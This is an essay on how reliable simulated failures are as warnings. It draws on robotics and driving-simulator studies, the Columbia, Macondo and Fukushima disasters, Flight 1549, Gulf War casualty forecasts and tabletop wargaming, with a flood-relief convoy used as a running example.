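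A fault found in simulation that doesn't recur in one real flight is not necessarily a false alarm, because it may depend on timing. In the simulator, the drone ignored the pilot in every run when the command came within the first second, in 65% of runs when it came one to five seconds in, and never after that. A pilot who waited six seconds would have seen no fault and concluded that it didn't exist. In *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), by Song, Gao and colleagues, a tester of automated cars describes real critical failures that occur only occasionally and are hard to reproduce even under identical conditions.

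*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) describes tests of a neural network that steers a small rover round a track using camera images. The researchers searched for changes to the images that would make the rover leave the track. They tried 60 such changes on the physical rover, having simulated each one twice, which gave 120 comparisons. A failure counted as reproduced if the real rover also left its track.

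| | Real rover left the track | Real rover stayed on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated rover left the track | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated rover stayed on | 28 | 31 |

When the simulated rover failed, the real one failed 95% of the time (58 of 61). The simulation added less than that figure suggests, because the real rover failed in 72% of all the comparisons. If only 20% of the changes had been harmful, then by Bayes' rule the same error rates would mean that about 66% of simulated failures were correct. A simulated success was very weak evidence that the real rover would succeed, since the real rover left the track in 28 of the 59 cases in which the simulated one stayed on.

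The simulated track was also a large oval, while the physical one was a U with tighter turns and less room to recover. The paper suggests that sensor noise, friction and lighting may explain the failures that the simulator missed, but the harder track probably caused some of them as well. It may also have inflated the 95%, because almost any prediction of failure will appear correct if the physical test is hard enough. For example, if a simulation predicted that the convoy would fail in dry weather, a failure in a storm would not show that the prediction was right.

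### Failures repeated in another simulator

Physical tests are slow and sometimes dangerous, so many researchers check one simulator against another. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) compared three simulators using three lane-keeping systems. On one 70-metre road with three bends, the same system left the lane in two simulators but stayed in it in the third.

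Their program searched for roads on which the car would drift more than 2.2 metres from the centre of the lane. They called a failure valid only if it recurred in all three simulators. They ran a sample of the failing roads five times in each simulator that the search had not used, and the car had to fail every time. On average, 47% of the failures found using one simulator were valid, compared with 70% of those found using two together. An older method, which searches in two simulators separately and then combines the results, reached 65%.

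Results varied widely between pairs of simulators, which the averages don't show. Failures that the program found with the simulators BeamNG and Donkey recurred in the third simulator 99% of the time for one driving system and 98% for another, but only 25% for the last system. Agreement between two simulators is therefore weak evidence for a critic to cite until somebody knows how well that pair has done on similar problems.

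None of these cars drove on a real road. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco assume that a failure in all three simulators is a true defect, which is reasonable if the simulators make unrelated mistakes. However, two of the three use the same game engine and treat the car as a rigid body, so they may share some errors. Three convoy simulators could, for example, all leave out the same ferry. When simulators disagree, the failure may still be real, because the simulator that shows it may be the only one that models its cause.

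In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) compared fast, simple simulators with slow, detailed ones. In one pairing, the simple simulator gives the driving software the exact position of every obstacle, while in the detailed one the software has to work out the positions from a simulated laser scanner. The researchers ran 592 scenarios in both kinds of simulator, counting a failure when, for example, the car came too close to a pedestrian while still moving. The pass-or-fail result was the same in both kinds for 78.5% of scenarios with one driving system and 62.3% with the other.

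Most of this agreement was on successes. Only about ten of the 592 scenarios (1.7%) failed in both simulators, and at most about a quarter of the failures in either simulator also occurred in the other. A high overall rate of agreement can hide how rarely two simulators agree about failures. If each fails a tenth of all plans completely at random, they will agree on 82% of plans, because most plans pass in both, but only one in ten of the failures in one will recur in the other. An official who hears that two simulators usually agree should ask how often they agree about failures.

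The simple simulators were also poor at finding failures. In a scenario where another vehicle cuts in front of the car, six searches of at least 600 tests each in the simple simulator produced no failure that the detailed one confirmed. Searches in the detailed simulator found an average of 129, with about half as many tests. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues therefore trained a program to predict when the two simulators would agree, and used the simple one for those tests and the detailed one for the rest. Across all the scenarios, this method found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as the detailed simulator alone in the same time. It still missed some failures. When the researchers reran a sample of tests that had passed in the simple simulator, 20% failed in the detailed one in the pedestrian scenario and 16% in a highway scenario.

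"Confirmed" in this study means only that the failure happened in the detailed simulator. That simulator is probably closer to a real road, but the study doesn't measure how close. Its results are best treated as evidence that a failure can depend heavily on which simulator the critic chose.

### Predictions made before the test

In blind prediction contests, modellers submit forecasts before they see the result of a physical test, so they can't adjust their simulators to match it. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, started one in 2012. It gave engineers the design of a steel part with an unfamiliar shape and asked them to predict how the part would crack when a machine pulled it apart.

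*The Sandia Fracture Challenge* (Boyce, Kramer and colleagues, 2014) describes a contest in which 13 teams predicted the fracture of the same part, using methods that ranged from simple engineering calculations to elaborate simulations. Some methods did better than others, but the forecasts varied widely even though the teams were experts. In a second contest, 14 teams predicted the failure of a titanium alloy sheet under slow and fast loading, and three laboratories carried out the tests. The organisers again found weaknesses, including inconsistent assumptions about the forces and constraints at the edges of the sheet.

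The teams in the contests had to predict how much force the part would withstand and where the crack would run. They all knew that the part would break, so the contests did not test whether simulators can tell a sound part from a bad one. A critic of a convoy plan could similarly predict when the last truck will arrive and where the trucks will queue. If the critic predicts a queue at the bridge but a landslide delays the convoy, the critic was right that the convoy would be late but wrong about why, and deserves little extra trust the next time.

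The spread of the forecasts also shows that relying on one modeller is risky. Each team had a defensible model, but someone who saw only one forecast would not have known how far the others were from it. An official who sees one simulated failure likewise doesn't know how much the results of other defensible models would differ.

### Good rankings and wrong verdicts

Robotics researchers often ask the easier question of whether a simulator can identify the best of several control policies, the programs that turn what a robot senses into movements. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team, 2025) used a video-generating model as the simulator and compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials, covering eight versions of a policy and five tasks for a two-armed robot. The simulator could predict the versions' relative performance.

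Such a result is useful, but it doesn't mean that each simulated failure would happen in reality. Suppose a convoy has to arrive within 48 hours. Five plans for it arrive at hours 46, 49, 51, 53 and 57 in a simulator, and each would arrive six hours earlier in reality. The simulator ranks the plans perfectly, and the correlation between simulated and real arrival times is 1. But four plans miss the deadline in the simulator and only the last would miss it in reality, so three of the four simulated failures are false alarms.

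A second kind of error is that a simulator can match real success rates without predicting which trials will fail. Suppose one policy succeeds in 80% of trials and another in 40%, both in simulation and in reality. If accidents that the simulator can't reproduce, such as a cup slipping, decide each real trial, the better policy will drop the real cup 20% of the time, whether or not it dropped the cup in the matching simulated trial. A simulated failure then doesn't help predict the result of that real trial, even though a thousand simulated trials would give an excellent estimate of the success rate.

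The rover results are a milder example of this. Among the 27 image changes that sent both the simulated and the real rover off the track, those that did so sooner in simulation also tended to do so sooner in reality (correlation 0.62). The simulator was fairly good for ranking changes by severity, but it missed about a third of the physical failures, so it was a poor way to tell which changes were harmless.

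Running a few trials both in simulation and on a real robot can correct a simulator's average error. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) combines these paired trials with many simulated ones. This reduced the number of physical trials needed for an equally precise estimate by roughly a fifth to a quarter, which suggests that even a helpful simulator leaves most of the physical testing to be done.

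A simulator's ranking of two convoy plans can help an official choose between them if the simulator's errors affect both plans equally. If it overestimates the time needed to cross the hill bridge and both plans use that bridge, both will look slower, and the faster plan will probably still rank first. But if one plan uses a ferry instead, the error slows only the other plan and may reverse the ranking. Even a correct ranking doesn't show whether the better plan is good enough.

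### Why engineers disagree about the gap

*Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of eight engineers at ANYbotics, a Swiss company that makes four-legged inspection robots. The company had spent six months using a program that searches for obstacle courses on which a simulated robot fails. Half of the engineers were only marginally concerned about the gap between simulation and reality, and the other half were not concerned at all.

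Song and colleagues got a different account from their interviews with nine practitioners at nine companies that work on automated driving. The interviewees complained about differences between simulation and reality in sensors, materials, reflections and physical interactions, and the study concludes that fidelity "remains an unresolved limitation". Some also said that driving software can behave differently once engineers have compressed it to run on a vehicle's own computer, a problem that improving the simulated road would not fix.

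Much of the disagreement probably arises because the two groups want different things from a simulator. All eight ANYbotics engineers considered the tool useful for checking that a new version was no worse than the old one. In a pilot study on 429 difficult simulated courses, an early navigation program completed 40.3% and a newer one completed 71.2%. Neither figure estimates how often a program would succeed in a factory, because the search had picked the courses for their difficulty. The engineers only need the comparison to show which program is better, and the company tests on real robots before release. If a simulated failure is a false alarm, the company loses some of an engineer's time.

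The driving companies were discussing what evidence is enough to release a car onto public roads, where a wrong verdict can injure someone. Their simulators also have to reproduce more difficult conditions. ANYbotics tested its robot mostly among stationary boxes, cylinders and walls, whereas a car has to recognise pedestrians in shadow and in rain. Song and colleagues' interviewees said that the fidelity a simulator needs depends on its purpose, and that one good enough to test how a car plans its route may be unsuitable for testing how it recognises its surroundings. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of software testing in robotics, describes a similar division, with simulation used during development and physical tests used for validation.

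Both groups gave opinions rather than measurements. Only three of the eight ANYbotics engineers had hands-on experience with the tool, and the company kept its results from the six months confidential. One engineer said that every failure they had seen had already turned up in the simulator. This suggests that the simulator misses few real failures, but it doesn't show how many simulated failures would never happen to a real robot, which is what the convoy official needs to know. The official's situation is also more like the driving companies' than ANYbotics's, because no one will physically test the whole convoy between the simulation and the decision.

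## What happened when simulated warnings were disputed?

Like the convoy official, engineers at NASA, BP and a Japanese power company have had to act on a disputed simulation that no real test could settle in time. In each case, investigators or judges later worked out what the simulation had predicted, why people doubted it and what happened. These records are valuable, but they are a biased sample because a full inquiry usually happens only after something has gone badly wrong.

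### Columbia

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's external fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. Engineers found the strike on film the next day, when the shuttle was already in orbit. The plan was to bring the crew home as usual, and nobody could rehearse it.

According to the accident board's account, published by Spaceflight Now, Boeing analysts estimated from the film that the foam measured either 20 by 20 by 2 inches or 20 by 16 by 6, and was travelling at about 820 kilometres an hour. These estimates later proved very accurate. The analysts then used Crater, a Boeing formula that predicts how deep debris will penetrate the shuttle's heat-shield tiles. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile was thick, which could have let hot gas burn through the aluminium frame during re-entry.

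The engineers discounted this prediction for two reasons. In tests with small projectiles, Crater had predicted deeper holes than the projectiles made, so engineers regarded it as a "conservative" tool. The formula also left out the dense lower layer of each tile, which is much stronger than the fragile outside. The engineers concluded that the foam had not gone through the tiles.

The first reason did not apply to a piece of foam this large. Engineers had calibrated Crater on debris of about 3 cubic inches, a little more than the volume of a golf ball. The foam was 640 times that size by the larger estimate, 1,920 cubic inches, and 400 times by the board's own best estimate. Tests had shown that Crater overstated the damage from small debris, but nobody had measured whether it would overstate or understate the damage from a block the size of a small suitcase. A simulator that errs on the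 safe side within the range where it was tested may not do so outside that range. The engineers' second reason was better, because the dense layer is there whatever hits the tile, but the layer's greater strength did not show that it was strong enough to withstand this impact.

A second calculation attracted less attention. Panels of reinforced carbon, not tiles, protect the front edge of the wing. The analysts had a similar formula for these panels, which engineers had calibrated in 1984 with ice projectiles. It predicted that debris would penetrate a panel if it struck at more than 15 degrees. Another team had worked out 15 places where the foam might have landed. Twelve were on tile and only one was on the front edge, where the foam would have struck at 21 degrees, so the formula predicted a hole. The analysts reasoned that foam is less dense than ice, and judged that it would not penetrate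 at angles up to 21 degrees. Some engineers were uneasy about this, but nobody analyzed the panels further.

Columbia broke up on 1 February, 16 minutes before it was due to land, and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that the foam had breached the front edge of the wing near panel 8. During re-entry, superheated air entered through the hole and melted the wing's aluminium structure from inside.

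The board did not say the accident vindicated Crater, which had predicted damage to a different part of the wing. It criticised NASA for using the formula so far outside the conditions in which it had been tested, and found that the engineers never fully explained their assumptions and uncertainty to the managers. Engineers and one manager had asked three times for pictures of the wing in orbit, but senior managers declined to obtain them. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, said of possible damage that "there is not much we can do about it", a belief that would have given her little reason to seek more information.

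Crater's output was weak evidence of a burn-through, and even weaker evidence that the wing was safe. Once the engineers decided they could not take the predicted depth literally, the reasonable conclusion was that they did not know how bad the damage was. Instead, they used their judgment to adjust the prediction until it no longer gave them a reason to act. A photograph would have provided evidence that did not depend on the formula or their adjustments.

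### Macondo

In April 2010 the rig Deepwater Horizon had finished drilling BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, and BP wanted to seal the bottom with cement. Workers pump the cement down a steel pipe and out the bottom, and it rises through the gap between the pipe and the rock. If the pipe leans to one side, the cement tends to rise on the wider side and may leave channels of drilling mud, through which gas can later escape. Devices called centralizers keep the pipe in the middle, and BP had six on the rig.

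Halliburton, the cement contractor, simulated the cement job with a program called OptiCem. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) describes the runs. On 14 April Jesse Gagliano, a Halliburton engineer, assumed a well-centred pipe in an ideally shaped hole, and the program predicted no significant channelling. BP relied on that result when it chose the pipe's design. Gagliano then obtained measurements of the real hole and tried different numbers of centralizers. According to the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement's *Report Regarding the Causes of the April 20, 2010 Macondo Well Blowout* (2011), the predicted potential for gas flow was moderate with ten centralizers and minor with 21. BP had 15 more flown to the rig. On 18 April, after learning that BP would not use the extra centralizers, Gagliano ran the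 program with seven, and it predicted "SEVERE" gas flow.

John Guide, who led BP's wells team, rejected the extra centralizers because separate collars held them in place, and he feared that the collars would come off and jam the pipe on its way down. He also noted that the installation would take ten hours. Another BP engineer wrote that the job would "probably be fine", and the team expected to be able to repair bad cement afterwards. BP's objection had little to do with the accuracy of OptiCem. The team was weighing one risk against another, which is legitimate, but it did so without asking for a new run to show what six centralizers would do.

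The final warning was also easy to miss. Gagliano attached the report to an email at about nine in the evening, and it showed the predicted channels only as unexplained jagged lines in a diagram. BP witnesses later testified that they had not reviewed the gas-flow figures. Gagliano had mentioned channelling to BP staff, but told congressional investigators that losing control of the well had not been a concern. The main dispute over the simulation began after the accident.

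Halliburton finished pumping the cement early on 20 April. That evening oil and gas surged up the well and exploded, killing 11 men, and almost five million barrels of oil escaped over the next 87 days. Nobody disputes that the cement had failed to seal the well.

Halliburton argued that events had followed its simulation, with channels forming and the cement failing because BP had used too few centralizers. The National Commission's lawyers did not accept this, because the run of 18 April did not describe the well that BP had cemented. It assumed seven evenly spaced centralizers, but BP used six, unevenly spaced. The Bureau found more errors. The run put the pressure in one oil-bearing layer at 13.97 pounds per gallon, the unit drillers use, although measurements had given 12.5 to 12.6. It gave the centralizers a diameter of 8.6 inches when they measured 10.5, and had wrong figures for the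 temperature, the drilling mud and an oil pumped ahead of the cement.

Halliburton pointed out that BP had supplied the inputs. The commission's lawyers replied that this was irrelevant, since a run with wrong inputs is unreliable whoever supplied them. They also acknowledged that the model was the most accurate anyone had made before the blowout, and that correcting its inputs might not have removed the channels it predicted. For example, correcting the number of centralizers, which was one too high, should have made the predicted channeling worse.

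Halliburton could have settled this by repeating the run with the right inputs. Ten months after the blowout it had published no such result, and the lawyers inferred that a corrected run would not help its case. Later evidence supported their suspicion. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Halliburton Pleads Guilty to Destruction of Evidence* describes how a Halliburton manager ordered simulations in May 2010 that compared six centralizers with 21, using a newer program. They showed little difference, and the manager had them destroyed. In June a more experienced employee repeated the comparison, got the same result and deleted it on the manager's instructions. These runs weaken Halliburton's explanation, which required the number of centralizers to matter a great deal, but they don't prove that six were enough, because 21 might have been equally bad.

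The commission's lawyers also rejected BP's claim that the shortage of centralizers had probably not contributed to the failure. BP offered little technical analysis of its own. It had also relied on OptiCem on 14 April, when the result favoured its design, but disregarded the unfavourable run of 18 April. Anyone judging a dispute over a simulator can look for this pattern, because a party that doubts only unwelcome results probably has no settled view of the simulator's accuracy.

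The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana (2014) went further than the commission and found that using six centralizers had not caused the cement to fail. The day before the blowout, the crew had struggled to push mud through the blocked pipe, raising the pressure until something gave way. In the court's view, this tore an opening near the bottom of the pipe, and most of the cement later flowed through it to the wrong place.

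Part of the evidence came from another model. A contractor had calculated that pumping mud at four barrels a minute would take a pressure of 570 pounds per square inch, but the crew measured between 340 and 400. BP eventually decided that the prediction must have been wrong, and still maintains this. The court found it more convincing that the prediction was roughly right and the pipe had a hole in it. Even so, when a measurement differs from a simulation, people should at least consider that the real system may no longer be in the condition they assumed.

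BP also offered its own simulations. Its expert witness, Morten Emilsen, ran hundreds of them with different assumptions about how the oil had entered the pipe, and kept the one that best matched the pressures recorded on the rig. In that run, the oil entered through the intended openings at the bottom. But Emilsen had never simulated a breach in the pipe above those openings, so he could not say whether it would have matched the records equally well. The court therefore held that his work did little to discredit the theory of a breach.

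The investigators never agreed on a cause. The commission's lawyers thought a breach was a remote possibility and that the exact cause might never be known. The Bureau favoured three other explanations, including mud mixing with the cement at the bottom of the pipe. BP objected to the court's reliance on the expert behind the breach theory, and the court rejected the objection in its *Order as to BP's Motion to Amend the Phase One Findings* (2014).

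The District Court rejected OptiCem's explanation of the cause but held that BP should have acted on the warning. The prediction of channels was one of several reasons to run a cement bond log, which uses sound to locate the cement. The team that could run the test was already on the rig, but BP sent it home on the morning of 20 April. A BP manager estimated that the test would take 10 to 12 hours and cost about $528,000, while the testing company estimated the cost at less than $200,000. The court found that the test would have shown that the cement was in the wrong place, and that not running it was a substantial cause of the blowout.

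### Fukushima

The warning about the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant came three years before the disaster. According to the Supreme Court of Japan's *Case seeking restoration, etc* (2022), a government committee concluded in 2002 that a very large earthquake could strike anywhere along the Japan Trench, off the country's east coast. The committee put the chance at about 20% within 30 years. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had an affiliate calculate what the resulting tsunami would do. The modellers took a fault model that explained a destructive tsunami of 1896, moved it to the sea off Fukushima, and repeated the calculation many times, varying the fault's properties within reasonable limits.

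TEPCO received the results around April 2008. In the worst case, the water rose to 15.707 metres above sea level on the southeast side of the site, where the main buildings stood on ground 10 metres high. The water was about 2.6 metres deep beside one of the reactor buildings. On the east side, the wave stayed below ground level. The figure of 15.707 metres looks very precise for a calculation that depended on the assumed location of an earthquake.

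TEPCO had more doubts about the earthquake than about the wave. It began to study defences against a tsunami of this size, then decided not to build anything immediately and asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to research the committee's assessment. The request was reasonable, but the plant kept running in the meantime with its emergency generators in buildings that had flooded in the calculation.

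On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck. Its tsunami magnitude, which measures an earthquake's size by the tsunami it causes, was 9.1, while the committee had expected about 8.2. Water came over the east side as well as the southeast and was up to 5.5 metres deep near the main buildings. It disabled the emergency power supply, and the fuel in three reactors overheated and was badly damaged.

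Former residents sued the government, arguing that the minister should have forced TEPCO to act. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled against them, although it called the 2008 estimate reasonable and said it matched the worst scenario imaginable at the time. The court reasoned that the normal defence before the accident was a seawall, and that a wall designed for the estimated wave would have protected mainly the southeast side. The real tsunami would probably have flooded the site anyway, so the court could not find that an order from the minister would have prevented the accident.

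To reach this conclusion, the judges had to predict what a wall that nobody built would have done. The high court in Sendai had ruled the other way in 2020. It presumed that an order would have prevented the accident, because the government had not shown that the accident was unavoidable. The Supreme Court would not presume this. Both courts considered the same simulation, and much of their disagreement was about who had to prove whether an order would have prevented the accident.

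They also had to decide which defences to consider. In a separate opinion, Justice Kanno wrote that experts before the accident had not regarded waterproofing the buildings as a reliable measure against tsunamis. But Kanno thought both TEPCO and the government had been too slow to check the committee's assessment. Justice Miura dissented from the judgment.

Courts differed about TEPCO's executives as well. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay the company about 13 trillion yen in a shareholder lawsuit. The court thought they should have acted on the warning, and that waterproofing important parts of the plant could have prevented the disaster. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of two former executives on criminal charges of negligence. The Tokyo High Court reversed the civil ruling that June, holding that the executives could not have foreseen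 the tsunami.

None of these rulings decides whether the simulation was good evidence that the plant would flood. The criminal case was about whether prosecutors had proved that individuals were negligent, and the residents' case depended on whether a government order would have helped. Someone could fully accept the 2008 estimate and still think the government should win. The official in the convoy case should be equally careful about quoting a legal verdict as a judgment on a simulator.

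### Right about the failure, wrong about the cause

Crater predicted a hole in the tiles, but the foam made a hole in the front edge of the wing. OptiCem predicted channels in the cement, but the court found that the cement had gone to the wrong place. The tsunami calculation was closer. It correctly showed seawater among the buildings, but the real wave was much larger and crossed a side of the site that had stayed dry in the calculation.

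The credit due to a warning that predicts failure for the wrong reason depends on the decision it was meant to inform. If the only choice is whether to go ahead, the warning still points to the right answer. But most plans can be changed, and the planner will normally change the part that failed in the simulation. Stronger tiles would not have saved Columbia. On the court's account, 21 centralizers would not have saved Macondo either. Sending the convoy in small groups would prevent a queue at the hill bridge but would not protect it from a landslide.

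A check that works whatever the cause of the problem is often more useful than a repair. A good photograph of the wing could have revealed damage to the tiles or the front edge. The cement log would have shown that the cement was misplaced, whatever the cause. For the convoy, a scout might drive ahead and report any obstruction by radio. A disputed simulation can justify a check like this even if the official thinks the simulation is probably wrong about the details, provided the check takes little effort compared with the possible loss.

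This would not have been enough at Fukushima, because nobody could inspect a future tsunami. The nearest equivalent was a defence that worked against water from any direction, such as waterproof rooms for the emergency generators. The district court that ruled against the executives considered such defences, while the Supreme Court mainly considered a wall. A planner who accepts that a simulation has found a real weakness but doubts its details should favour a remedy that does not depend on those details.

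### Flight 1549

People also use simulators after an accident to test whether a rejected plan would have worked. US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of birds shortly after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York on 15 January 2009. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s official accident report, *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), says the aircraft lost almost all its thrust and came down on the Hudson River about 8.5 miles from the airport. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, had judged it too risky to turn back.

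The investigators could only use a simulator to test Sullenberger's judgment that he could not get back to LaGuardia. CBS News reported that pilots at the Airbus training centre in Toulouse, flying a simulator set to match the conditions of the flight, repeatedly turned back after losing the engines and landed at LaGuardia. Taken alone, these results suggested that Sullenberger could have landed there too.

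However, the successful pilots had turned back immediately. ABC7 New York noted that Sullenberger would have had to do so with little or no time to assess the situation, and without knowing whether the aircraft could reach the runway. FunFactz's *NTSB Simulations Proved the Hudson Was the Only Choice*, a popular article rather than a technical source, describes another test in which the pilot waited 35 seconds before turning, to allow a realistic amount of time for the decision, and the simulated aircraft crashed short of the runway.

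The simulator may have reproduced the aircraft's flight perfectly in both tests, but the first set of runs left out the time a person needed to understand the emergency and choose a response. That omission produced false confidence that the aircraft could have returned to LaGuardia. A convoy simulation can have the same flaw if its trucks turn round the minute the valley road closes, because real drivers would first have to hear about the closure.

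The test with a delay is also limited. A return that works with no delay and fails after 35 seconds might still work after ten, so the simulations did not prove that the river was the only choice, despite the headline. To settle this, investigators would need runs with many different delays and evidence of how quickly real crews decide what to do after both engines stop.

All 155 people aboard the real flight survived. The safety board, as quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, concluded that landing on the river "provided the highest probability that the accident would be survivable". Airbus had told the board that a return was technically feasible but the river seemed the most appropriate choice. The simulations showed that a return could succeed, but Sullenberger had to consider how likely it was to succeed and what would happen if it didn't. An aircraft that fell short of LaGuardia would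 have come down in a densely populated part of the city.

### Warnings that did not come true

Columbia, Macondo and Fukushima are famous because disaster followed the warning, so they make dismissing a simulation look like a mistake more often than it is. In the 1991 Gulf War, governments went ahead despite alarming forecasts of American casualties, and casualties soon turned out to be far lower than predicted.

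Iraq occupied Kuwait in August 1990, and the United States and its allies planned to drive the Iraqi army out. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that Joshua Epstein of the Brookings Institution had built a complicated computer model of the war, which projected at least 1,049 American deaths even in a "best-case" victory. Officials expected even more deaths. According to The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016), in December 1990 they anticipated 20,000 American casualties, including 7,000 killed in action. In mid-February, the U.S. Army's personnel command still forecast 20,000 casualties in the first five days of combat.

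Trevor Dupuy, a retired army colonel who had built models of combat from the records of past wars, was a prominent critic of such figures. The Dupuy Institute's *Forecasting the 1990-1991 Gulf War* (2016) describes how he presented estimates to a committee of Congress on 13 December 1990. *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm* notes that his estimates were for much lower casualties and a shorter war. The dispute was between models, and there was no comparable recent war to show which was better.

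The ground war lasted four days and four hours. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the TNDA 1990-91 Gulf War Forecast* (2016) lists 615 American casualties, with 148 killed and 467 wounded in action. The official forecast was therefore more than 30 times too high, Epstein's best case was seven times the number killed in action, and even Dupuy's forecast was too high. Another 235 Americans died from other causes, but including them brings total deaths only to 383.

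Some of the errors count more heavily against the forecasters than others. A single war can't refute a prediction that heavy losses are likely, because an unlikely result may have occurred. But Epstein's best case was supposed to be a lower limit on deaths, and the war's far smaller death toll shows that he set it too high. The Los Angeles Times also mentions a forecast of at least 10,000 deaths under a different plan, a 12-week advance on Baghdad. The war did not test that forecast because the allies stopped long before Baghdad.

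Brookings' *Estimating Casualties in a War to Overthrow Saddam* later observed that scholars had largely relied on models and data developed for a war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. Virtually all their estimates were too high, although they were generally more accurate than the Pentagon's. The models presumably assumed that the Iraqi army would fight much as a Soviet one would. If so, the broad agreement among the forecasters was less reassuring than it looked, because their estimates largely rested on the same assumption.

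It is also debatable whether these forecasts showed that the plan would fail. The aim was to free Kuwait, and Epstein's model projected an allied victory. The projection would count as a simulated failure only if the planners had also promised to keep deaths below some limit, such as a thousand. In that case it would have been a false alarm, and a government that trusted it might have called off a war that would have met both aims.

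Macondo offers a less familiar record of overridden warnings. Halliburton gave the Bureau information about its cement jobs from January 2005 to the day of the blowout. The program had rated the potential for gas flow as severe in 53 jobs off the United States, Brazil, Norway and Britain, including 11 in the deep water of the Gulf of Mexico. The Bureau noted that companies had successfully completed jobs with this rating before. If all 53 held, then counting Macondo, only one of 54 severe ratings preceded a failure, or less than 2%.

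The true share may be higher, since a crew can find and repair bad cement before anything escapes. But the comparison helps explain why the word "SEVERE" did not alarm experienced engineers, and why they might have been right to ignore it on an ordinary well. Macondo was not an ordinary well, because BP was using little cement and pumping it slowly, with no second barrier in place if the cement failed. To decide what the rating meant there, BP would have needed to know how often cement had failed on wells with similar problems, and Halliburton's records were the place to start.

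## What can a tabletop wargame show about a plan?

The warnings about Columbia, Macondo and Fukushima relied on calculations of what foam, cement and water would do. Plans also fail because of what people decide, which is harder to calculate. In a tabletop wargame, real people make the decisions, so they can make choices that the planners never considered. But a plan may fail in a game more because of the players or the umpire than because of its own flaws.

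### From a plan to an outcome

A game begins with a scenario, which describes who is involved, what each side has and what has just happened. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) explains that in American military games, Blue is the friendly side, Red is the opponent, and a Control or White cell runs the game. The players choose their moves, someone decides what the moves achieve (called adjudication), and the players respond to the new situation. Afterwards, players and analysts discuss what happened and why.

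Adjudication can follow fixed rules or an umpire's judgment. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, calls the first kind of game rigidly assessed. Its rules and tables determine who moves, who sees whom and who wins each fight, so nobody can steer the outcome. In a freely assessed game, umpires decide what the moves lead to, and they may have an outcome in mind. If the sponsor wants to see how a staff copes with losing a port, the umpires may invent a battle in which the staff's side loses the port.

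Suppose the official in the flooded district plays out the convoy plan as a tabletop game. One player runs the convoy, another runs the hospital, and an umpire decides what the flood does. The hospital player closes the hill bridge to trucks for five hours so that ambulances can cross. The umpire rules that the trucks need another hour to restart, and a dice roll causes a breakdown that delays them two more. The last truck arrives at hour 52, four hours late.

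The official can trace the failure by recalculating the arrival time without each delay. The convoy arrives at hour 50 without the breakdown, at hour 51 without the umpire's extra hour, and at hour 49 without either, which is still late. But if the hospital had left the bridge open, the convoy would have arrived at hour 47, even with the other two delays. The failure therefore depends on the hospital player's decision, so the official should ask the real hospital whether it would close the bridge. This arithmetic is only a first check, since the players might have made different moves after a different ruling.

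Lucky dice rolls can decide a wargame. Rubel describes a teaching game in which a small Red force crushed a larger Blue fleet this way. Red needed a one or a two on a ten-sided die to score a hit, and rolled five hits in a row, which has a probability of 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000. A Blue player complained, "This is a dice game, not a capabilities game!" Thousands of computer runs would show that such a result is rare, but staffs play most wargames only once.

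Players can also cause losses that could look like faults in the plan. Rubel finds that they take more risks than real commanders, because nobody dies and their losses don't matter after the game ends. In Cold War games, Blue players often lost amphibious ships after leaving them in exposed positions. Players may also stop trying if they think the umpires are treating them unfairly.

### Telling a finding from "valid-looking garbage"

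Rubel, who ran the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, thinks games can produce valid knowledge, meaning knowledge useful for solving problems. But he warns that they can also produce "valid-looking garbage", and that the two are hard to tell apart. He considers most knowledge from games conditional. A game can indicate what might happen and why, but someone still has to judge whether the real situation is similar enough to the game.

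Rubel's main test is to trace each result back to the decisions and rulings that produced it. A list of events has no value by itself, because none of them happened. An analyst also has to look for artifacts, Rubel's term for defects in the game that break the link between cause and effect. For example, an umpire may use the wrong table to decide a battle, or a faulty display may show a unit in the wrong place. An analyst may excuse such an error as the fog of war only if the designers meant to include it.

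The players must also understand the plan they are testing and try to win, or at least follow their doctrine faithfully. If the only output is what the participants said, they held a discussion rather than a game. Rubel adds that someone with no stake in the result should run the game, or at least analyze it, because sponsors tend to miss findings that threaten them.

Rubel's example of a misleading game is one the Naval War College held in 2000. Blue's commanders used a new computer network to decide quickly, struck first and won decisively, and the official assessment praised the network. Rubel, who was watching, noticed that a few experts were playing the national leadership and that the game's directors had pressed them to decide fast. Real leaders might have taken much longer, in which case the network's speed would have mattered less.

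Some findings don't need this caution because they can be checked outside the game. In a homeland security game, a state emergency agency learned that it had to formally request federal help rather than expect it to arrive. The agency could confirm this by looking up the law. A convoy game might similarly show that nobody has the authority to keep the bridge open.

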